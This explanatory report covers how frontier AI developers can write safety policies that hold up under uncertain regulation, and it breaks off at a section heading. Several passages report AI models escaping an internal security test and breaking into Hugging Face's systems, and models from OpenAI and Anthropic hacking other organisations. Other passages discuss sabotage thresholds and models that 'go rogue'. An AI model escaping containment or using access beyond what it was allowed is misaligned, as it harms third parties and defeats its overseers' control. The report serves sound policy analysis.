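# Designing frontier AI safety policies that hold up when regulation diverges and cannot be forecast

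## Frontier safety policies and deep uncertainty about regulation

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Its frontier safety policy states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's comparison of the policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

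Developers sell their models across borders, and lawmakers in several places are writing rules for them. A developer therefore has to write its safety policy before it knows which laws will bind it, where, or when. It can forecast the laws and fit the policy to the forecast, or it can look for a policy that does tolerably well under many different laws. Planners in defence, water supply and climate policy have taken the second approach when they could not forecast the future. Both approaches have drawbacks, and the choice depends a good deal on how reliable the forecast can be.

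### What a policy contains

Policies vary in length and rigour, but most have the same parts. Capability thresholds describe what a model must be able to do before the developer treats it as dangerous. Evaluations test how close a model is to those thresholds. Safeguards prevent users from misusing a released model and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Halting conditions state when the developer will stop a release or training. The policies also set out who makes decisions, who checks them, and how the company may change the text.

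METR counted how many of the twelve policies had each part:

| Part | Policies that have it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the text | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
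| Evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All twelve companies kept a way to change their policies, and four named no condition under which they would stop developing a model.

METR's count includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for the automation of research, above all AI research. Anthropic defines these thresholds in words rather than test scores. For instance, a model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.

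Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy attached a list of required controls to each level of capability. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and its recommendations now depend on whether a developer can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its evidence, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and make the decisions that follow from it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026.

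OpenAI's release of its model Astra is an example of such a policy in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of threshold. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each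 step. Reaching the highest threshold did not prevent Astra's release, but it did lead to stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI released the model with these protections two days later and described them in its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it applied it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the revision in August, along with new monitoring that carries a compute overhead of about 20 percent. In the breach, OpenAI's models escaped an internal security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and OpenAI was still working on a framework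 for that documentation too. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards arranged by stage, with sealed environments during research, close monitoring in internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

### What a policy rests on

A developer may make a promise in its frontier safety policy because of its own view of the risk, because the law requires it, or because its rivals do the same. For example, a developer might promise to have outsiders review each new model. If it did so out of worry about the model, it has reason to drop the promise once the worry passes. If it did so because of a statute, it loses that reason when the statute is repealed. If it only wanted to keep level with its competitors, it will watch whether they keep their own promises. The wording may be identical in all three cases, so anyone planning for changes in the law needs to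 know which promises depend on it.

Developers can find it hard to settle their own view of risk. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a model can cross that threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes AI progress running at double its earlier pace, or expects it to, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to accelerate progress further.

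Informed people can disagree about whether that has happened. METR, which had seen non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged its newest released model to be below the threshold. The next day, it amended a share prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), to declare the threshold met because of the progress it expected from future models. These statements are compatible because the threshold's definition covers expected as well as observed progress, but they show how much the policy's effect depends on judgement.

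A developer can also act on its view of risk outside the conditions its policy lists. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to pause in circumstances its policy does not cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

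Companies mostly address legal duties in documents separate from their safety policies. Anthropic writes that its policy may meet some regulatory requirements, and that it will deal separately with any that exceed or differ from it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to Californian and European requirements, and it kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. This separation is useful because companies need not revise the whole safety policy when a new statute passes.

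The separation is incomplete, though. California's SB 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the promises a company makes in its framework become legally binding. Companies also influence lawmakers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the European Union, so a developer's own policy may help shape the regulation it is trying to forecast.

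Rivals matter because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In version 3.4, its promises to delay depend on competitors' progress and safeguards. Anthropic will delay a model that crosses the research threshold, until it can make a strong safety argument, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If a rival merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.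 If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

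### Risk with known odds, and deep uncertainty

A developer can test its own models and watch what its rivals release, but it has less evidence about future law. The kind of ignorance it faces affects which planning methods make sense.

Ordinary risk comes with known odds. A motor insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash next year, but it has decades of records and knows roughly how many will. With odds like these a planner can score each possible action $a$ by listing the futures $s$ that might arrive, multiplying the value of the action in each future by the probability of that future, and adding up the results:

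$$EV(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,V(a,s)$$

The planner then picks the action with the highest expected value. Uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities $p(s)$ or how actions lead to outcomes, which $V(a,s)$ depends on.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $10 million on a programme of outside audits. If a law later requires audits and the developer has none, a delayed release will cost it $40 million. The programme is worth funding if the chance of such a law is above one in four, so an agreed estimate of 60 percent would justify it. But the company's lawyers may put the chance at 10 percent and its lobbyists at 60. The two groups would then recommend opposite decisions, and there is no long run of similar cases to show which estimate is right. The developer may also not know whether a regulator would accept its audits, which would make the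 programme's benefit uncertain as well.

Deep uncertainty varies in degree. Planners can sometimes rank possible futures by likelihood but cannot assign them probabilities. In other cases they can list the futures but not rank them, and in the worst case they cannot list them all.

Regulation of frontier AI may be a case of deep uncertainty, partly because the science behind it is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and warns that uncoordinated efforts, including regional ones, may diverge over what applies where. The rules are also still being proposed and revised. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), offers principles for future legislation, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen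 their rules repeatedly as capabilities grow.

### Starting from the forecast or from the policy

Planners usually predict and then act. Analysts first agree on how likely each future is, then rank the options against that forecast and recommend the best one. This works well when good forecasts exist, and ignoring them would be foolish. Without good forecasts, the procedure tends to produce overconfidence. It also lets opponents of a plan attack the forecast without discussing the plan, which may be sounder than the forecast. And it draws attention towards whatever can be predicted, whether or not the decision depends on it.

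The alternative reverses the order, so planners begin with one or more candidate policies, test each against many possible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again. The goal is a robust policy, one that performs well compared with other policies over a wide range of futures. It may well not be the best policy for the future that arrives.

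In the audit example, the candidate plan might be to do nothing until a law requires audits. That plan fails if the law takes effect before the developer can find auditors. The lawyers and the lobbyists can compare how much notice a legislature is likely to give with how long it takes to hire auditors, even if they disagree about whether the chance of a law is 10 percent or 60 percent. They might find that paying an auditing firm a small retainer now removes most of the problem, and both groups could then support the retainer.

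The best-known method of this kind, Robust Decision Making (RDM), grew out of an argument at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to the military. In the early 1980s RAND was putting great effort into computer simulations of combat, which were meant to guide decisions on weapons and strategy. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a task force to the South Atlantic. Both sides' forces were known, and the long voyage left time to run the models before the fighting began, so sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were meant to give insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight from a model was worth if nobody trusted its predictions.

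RDM's developers later concluded that the sceptics had asked the wrong question. Britain won the war but lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack. Even without forecasting that loss, a model could have been useful if it had helped the British decide which ships to send and how to use them.

In 1993, Steve Bankes of RAND stated the argument more clearly. He distinguished models that combine known facts into a validated stand-in for the real world from exploratory models, which trace the consequences of many different assumptions without favoring any of them. Analysts can use exploratory models where missing data or competing theories make validation impossible. RDM combined this idea with scenario planning, formal decision analysis, and a technique that RAND had devised to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. That technique consists of searching a written plan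 for assumptions that would make it fail if they proved false.

Water agencies have used the method to test their supply plans, and analysts have applied it to climate policy. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, uses it to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. He presents it as a way to manage uncertainty by choosing actions suited to it, without relying on science to remove all the uncertainty that matters. Related methods have spread to transport, where planners in Sacramento tested a 2016 regional plan against 10,000 modelled futures that varied in factors such as fuel prices and employment.

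Water planners can start from tested models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of a legislature. A developer that borrows the planners' method has to use judgement to fill in many of the links between policy, law and outcome. If the analysts get a link wrong, running the model ten thousand times will not correct it.

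## Framing the decision: aims, commitments and assumptions

RDM starts with a discussion rather than a model. The people who have a say in a decision first agree on what they want, what they can do and what they cannot control. At a frontier developer, they would include safety researchers, lawyers and sales staff, who are unlikely to start out with the same view of these things.

They usually record the result in a four-box table called XLRM, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the facts that affect the outcome but are outside the decision-makers' control. L stands for levers, the choices open to the decision-makers. R stands for the relationships that link choices and uncertainties to outcomes, often expressed as a computer model. M stands for the measures of success.

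RDM analysts who compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies, for example, had two levers and therefore four strategies: a tax, a subsidy, both, or neither. They measured world economic output and greenhouse gas emissions around mid-century. The relationships came from a simulation of firms choosing among energy technologies, and the uncertainties were thirty inputs to it, such as the future cost of solar power.

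A frontier developer might fill in the table like this:

| Box | Contents |
|---|---|
| X: outside uncertainties | Which laws pass, where and when; how strictly regulators enforce them; whether federal law displaces state law (preemption); what rivals release, and with what safeguards; how fast capabilities grow |
| L: choices | Capability thresholds; evaluations; safeguards and security; halting conditions; outside review; which markets to enter, and when |
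| R: relationships | How long the company needs to prepare for a new duty; how far a safeguard lowers the chance of harm; how customers and regulators react to a weakened promise |
| M: measures | Risk reduction; delay; cost; legal exposure; public trust |

Which category an item belongs in depends on who is deciding. A new testing law is an uncertainty for the developer and a lever for the legislature. Developers also lobby, so the categories overlap somewhat even for them. Sorting items is still useful because company plans often mix the categories. For example, a promise to commission outside tests "when the law requires it" combines a choice (whether to test) with an uncertainty (whether a law will come). Separating them lets the team ask whether it would want the tests even without a law.

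Some of the relationships are simple. If a law imposes a duty that takes time to prepare for, a developer that waits for the law will lose

$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\ \text{preparation time} - \text{notice})$$

If outside tests take nine months to arrange and the law gives six months' notice, the developer will be three months short. Engineers can estimate the preparation time, and lawyers can estimate the notice period. Other relationships are much harder to quantify. For example, nobody can say with confidence how much public trust a company loses when it weakens a promise, so a precise number would be misleading.

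### Measuring success without a single score

The five measures need definitions before anyone can score a policy on them, and the definition of risk is already contentious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal duties, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's safety policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A safeguard that prevented a $2 billion cyberattack would clearly reduce risk under OpenAI's definition but might not under Anthropic's.

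Delay and cost are easier to measure. A developer can count the months between finishing a model and releasing it, and measure the computing power its safeguards consume, such as the 20 percent overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI's new monitoring. Legal exposure includes fines, lawsuits, blocked sales and, where a statute makes the company's published promises binding, penalties for breaking them. A more ambitious policy can therefore increase exposure as well as reduce it. Public trust has no natural unit, so a developer would have to rely on surveys, customer losses or the judgement of people who follow the company.

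It is tempting to give each measure a weight and add them up. A policy with scores $m_i$ and weights $w_i$ then gets a total of

$$S = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Suppose a careful policy scores 9 out of 10 on risk reduction and 3 on speed, and a quick policy scores 3 and 9. With equal weights, both get 6. If risk reduction has 60 percent of the weight, the careful policy wins by 6.6 to 5.4, and if speed has 60 percent, the quick one wins by the same margin. The result depends on the weights, which are what the researchers and the sales staff disagree about. A board that sees only the two equal totals cannot tell that the quick policy exposes the public to far more danger.

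Delay and cost fall mostly on the company, while much of the risk falls on strangers who never agreed to it. A weighted sum of delay, cost and risk allows a saving for the company to cancel out a danger to those strangers. The board still has to choose a policy, and its choice will imply rough weights, but keeping the measures separate lets the directors see what they are giving up. They can also set a limit on a measure, for example by refusing any policy whose risk exceeds a certain level, however much money it saves.

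### Assumption-Based Planning

A developer with a published safety policy can examine it with Assumption-Based Planning, an Army technique that RDM builds on. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993) developed it because the Army's long-range planners had been extrapolating current trends into a most likely future, an approach that worked poorly once the Cold War ended.

In assumption-based planning, an assumption is a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. It is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly were the claim false. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls these important assumptions load-bearing. Planners list them, including any that nobody wrote down. They then choose how many years ahead to look and mark each assumption that a plausible event within that period would make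 false. They do not have to say how likely the events are, so the technique suits people who cannot agree on a forecast.

The planners then prepare for the assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. A shaping action is meant to control whether an assumption holds. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. Dewar gives the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. If you have booked a table outdoors, a forecast of rain is a signpost. Dewar also compares a company that has planned on a favourable regulatory ruling to someone waiting for a reply to the dinner invitation, because in both cases a refusal would make the plan fail.

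Hedging is the harder of the two kinds of action to think up, because planners must treat a possible failure as though it had already happened and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and should not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. A developer watching its competitors' safety announcements has to consider whether they are ambiguous or intended to mislead.

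The evidence that the technique works is thin. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans appeared to assume that the late-1990s economic boom would continue. Dewar's team pointed this out in late 2000, and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. The company was less surprised than it would have been, but not entirely prepared. The 1993 report says that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, and its criterion for this one is whether planners find it useful. However, a developer could do the exercise in a few days with only its existing policy and some sceptical colleagues.

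### Four assumptions in published policies

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but acknowledges that readers could easily have taken the policy for something more binding. Anthropic gave up the unconditional approach in February 2026. Many people who relied on the commitment seem not to have noticed the written assumption that rivals would make similar ones.

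A less obvious assumption concerns who might steal model weights. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic advises developers of models that can automate research to defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats, which would save a good deal of effort while the regime lasted. If a member left, the others would suddenly have to defend against a capable company they had not planned for, and strengthening their security might take a long time.

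OpenAI may loosen its requirements in response to a less careful rival, but its ability to do so also depends on what it knows about others. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. The clause therefore assumes that OpenAI can measure both the rival's safeguards and its own effect on overall risk. Anthropic has made promises that depend on competitors, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether their conditions apply. If several developers adopt a clause like OpenAI's, they could together add a lot of risk even if each is correct that its own change adds little.

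The last example is legal. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for both the catastrophic risks in the Californian statute and the systemic risks in the European one. A single term works while the two definitions remain close. If either legislature changed its definition substantially, the same text might no longer satisfy both laws. OpenAI is trying to keep the rules aligned, and in its policy proposals it calls on governments to establish harmonised frameworks for transparency and accountability.

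The four cases could produce a list of actions like this one:

| Load-bearing assumption | Shaping action | Hedging action | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals will make similar commitments | Publish safety methods that rivals can copy; argue for common rules | Decide beforehand which safeguards stay if rivals refuse | A rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards |
| Members of a common safety regime will not steal from one another | Help to set up inspections | Build security that the company can tighten quickly | A member leaves or fails an inspection |
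| The company can tell how loosening its rules would affect total risk | Press for disclosure of safeguards | Let any loosened rule expire unless an outside reviewer supports it | Reviewers cannot get the data they need |
| Californian and European definitions will stay compatible | Urge governments to harmonise them | Draft the text so that it can split in two | Either legislature proposes a new definition |

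The hedge in the top row, a decision about what stays if rivals refuse, is the most difficult to make.

### The safety floor

A safety floor is a set of safeguards that a developer keeps whatever the law says. The basic case for it is that repealing a law does not make a model less dangerous. A model that could help someone build a weapon still can after the legislature abolishes the duty to test for that ability. A floor also saves the company from dismantling teams and systems that a later government may require again, and it gives customers and employees something to rely on when nobody can predict the law two years ahead.

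Anthropic's present policy contains something close to a partial floor. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the industry. As part of its own plans, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, though the details may change. These protections include automated filters on dangerous requests, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, and payments to people who find ways around them. Anthropic's board could still amend the policy.

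The main objection is that a developer bound alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic abandoned its broader pledge for this reason. It argues that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if somebody else releases one first, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic cannot. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

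Some simple arithmetic shows what the objection needs in order to succeed. Suppose that each unit of use of a developer's model carries a risk $r_0$ without the floor and a lower risk $r_1$ with it, and that a rival's model carries a risk $r_2$, which is higher than $r_1$. The floor slows the developer down or makes its product less attractive, so a share $s$ of its users move to the rival. Total risk still falls as long as

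$$s < \frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_2 - r_1}$$

If the developer's model has a risk of 3 without the floor and 1 with it, and the rival's model has a risk of 4, the floor lowers total risk as long as fewer than two-thirds of users leave. If the rival's model is no riskier than the developer's would have been without the floor, the floor cannot raise total risk, however many users leave. An objector must therefore show that the rival's model is riskier than that and that enough users would switch to it, not just that the developer would lose market share.

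The calculation treats all users alike, but someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the least protected model, so nearly all the dangerous users may move while ordinary customers stay. One developer's filters against misuse are therefore most valuable while that developer is ahead, and achieve much less once an equally capable, unprotected model is available. The calculation also leaves out the difference between these filters and safeguards against a model's own behaviour, which can prevent harm whatever other developers do. If OpenAI's models had been unable to escape their test, for example, Hugging Face would have avoided a breach.

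The calculation also leaves out the effect of a good example on other companies. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread through what he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He also reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for others to do so, and that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and the accord may have had other causes. Amodei concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. If a floor made a company lose its lead, its example would have less influence too.

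A floor should probably consist mainly of safeguards that work regardless of what rivals do, such as containment, monitoring and the security of weights, along with protections against misuse that the company can sustain. An unconditional promise to stop development is harder to defend, because a developer acting alone loses most by keeping it. A company may still decide to stop by itself, as Anthropic did when it paused releases in November, but outsiders could not have counted on that decision in advance the way they could count on a floor.

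If the floor is chosen this way, the danger is that affordability will determine which safeguards it includes. Rivals cannot undercut a floor made up only of cheap safeguards, but it may protect nobody. The risk measure has to set the minimum, and if the company cannot afford that minimum, the board should be told plainly.

### An example with four policies and four futures

An invented example makes it possible to compare policies without settling every dispute about real companies. Suppose a frontier developer sells its models in the United States and Europe and must adopt a safety policy this year. It is considering four:

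| Policy | What the developer does | Load-bearing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Promises only the shared minimum, the duties that every relevant jurisdiction imposes | It will have time to catch up wherever a law demands more |
| Forecast | Designs its safeguards and procedures around a light federal standard | That standard will pass and will stay light |
| Strict uniform | Follows the strictest plausible rules everywhere | It can afford them, and one set of rules can satisfy every regulator |
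| Core plus modules | Keeps a core of safeguards based on risk everywhere, and adds what local laws require | It has judged the risk correctly, and can add or remove local parts without disturbing the core |

The developer could face four regulatory futures. Under a light federal standard, Congress displaces the state laws and requires little beyond a published safety framework and reports of serious incidents. Under strict federal testing, a model has to pass government tests before the developer can release it. Under fragmented rules, American states and the European Union impose different duties on different dates. In a rollback, legislatures repeal the existing duties or regulators stop enforcing them, and nothing takes their place.

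In XLRM terms, the futures drastically simplify the uncertainties (X), and the policies are four settings of the levers (L). The measures (M) are the same five as before. A real analysis would need many more futures, including sequences such as a strict law that a later Congress repeals.

OpenAI's pair of frameworks roughly matches the core-plus-modules design. Only the Frontier Governance Framework depends on the computing-power thresholds that statutes use to define a covered model, so if a legislature changed those thresholds, OpenAI could revise that document and leave the Preparedness Framework alone. The match is imperfect because OpenAI can loosen the Preparedness Framework in response to a rival, whereas the core in the example is a safety floor.

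The policies differ most in a rollback. The shared minimum is then empty, so Minimum requires nothing, and Forecast loses the standard that justified its safeguards. Only Strict uniform and Core plus modules keep their safeguards when no law requires them. The example defines them that way, so this is not evidence that a real company would do the same. A rollback would also free the company's rivals from their duties, so its board would be under the greatest pressure to abandon the floor when nothing else required the safeguards.

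## Mapping the regulatory futures

Each of the four futures in the example combines several assumptions. Under strict federal testing, for instance, Congress takes over from the states, requires tests before release and presumably enforces that requirement. In practice, any of these could happen without the others. Congress might pass a strict statute without funding its enforcement, or a light one that still lets an official halt a training run overnight. A developer looking for the futures in which its policy fails has to vary these assumptions separately.

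One way to map regulatory futures is to describe each as a combination of settings on several dimensions. A dimension is included if changing its setting would alter what the company has to do. For each dimension, analysts search statutes, bills and regulators' decisions for the lightest and strictest settings that look possible. They then combine the settings and discard combinations that make no sense, such as strict enforcement of duties that do not exist. They do not have to estimate how likely any combination is.

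A frontier safety policy is mainly exposed to changes in who regulates, what the rules require, whether they cover training and internal use, how strictly and how soon regulators enforce them, and whether legal duties conflict. The developer in the example sells in the United States and Europe, so the evidence below comes from there. A company that also sold in China would have to consider Chinese law on each of these points.

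### Who regulates

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, so American developers' duties come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act combines incident reporting with an oversight office. On 6 July, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the only American law that requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. It also counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills, of which 150 have become law, so other states may still adopt different rules.

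The federal government has been trying to displace state rules since December 2025, when President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order had "neutered states' ability to regulate AI". Illinois passed its audit law less than four months later, so the order did not stop every legislature, though it may have discouraged some.

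A statute would be a stronger instrument. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper thought the wording could cover the three state laws on frontier developers.

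Seven weeks after the draft, the same two members introduced a more targeted bill, US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. Its preemption has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. Unless the bill passes in the last weeks of this Congress, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

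Even if the bill passed, states would keep some authority over AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and then sue to enforce the federal duties. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. The scope of that last exception is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts about which laws count as generally applicable, although it argues that a court would probably not include SB 53.

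The text has a second ambiguity. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and lawyers could argue about whether a duty that California imposed in 2026 is new. The map therefore needs a setting in which the federal and state governments both claim authority and the courts have not decided between them. The dispute could last for years, and a cautious developer would have to keep meeting the state duties in the meantime.

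### What the rules require

Disclosure is the lightest requirement and the one lawmakers agree on most. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to publish and carry out safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act would add a report on each new model at or before its release. Developers would also have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department once they had good reason to believe that a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model, had occurred.

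Outside review is the next step up, and its two forms would affect a safety policy very differently. A compliance audit checks whether a company has done what its framework promises, while an adequacy assessment checks whether those promises are good enough. A company that has promised very little can easily pass the audit and still fail the assessment.

The FRONTIER Act uses both, depending on the developer's size over the previous 36 months:

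| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

Licensed private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would carry out the assessments. They would judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate to ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have two weeks to describe its response. Because the categories depend on revenue and spending, a company could move into a stricter regime by growing, without any change in the law. Once the verification system was running, a company that made this move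 would have 90 days to hire a verifier.

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to get permission before they release a model. A release therefore goes ahead unless the government intervenes, whereas under an approval system an overworked agency would hold up every release. A developer that planned for one system could be badly unprepared for the other.

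A power to halt models has support in both parties. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Approval before release has less support so far. The main evidence that it will be required is a forecast by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who expects Congress to mandate testing and approval of the most powerful models.

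Liability rules can change separately from all of this. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, mentions strict liability for developers as something the next Congress might consider. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers, but not developers, from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models the verifiers had assessed. A developer could therefore pass every assessment and still face the whole claim if its model did serious damage.

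### Whether the rules reach training and internal use

A law that applies only to released models leaves a company free to train a dangerous model and use it in-house. Internal use can still harm others. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test.

The FRONTIER Act would close most of this gap. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending a model's development and internal use as well as its sale. Unless an order said otherwise, it would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A company that uses each model to help train the next could therefore have both suspended.

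The bill also covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Officials could raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with less computing power than that, the regulator would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

The EU's AI Act, which is already in force, exempts research. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting whether the Act applied to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked other organisations. But people familiar with the European Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission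 and the courts could settle the question either way without any change to the legislation, so a map based only on expected statutes would miss it.

### How strictly and how soon

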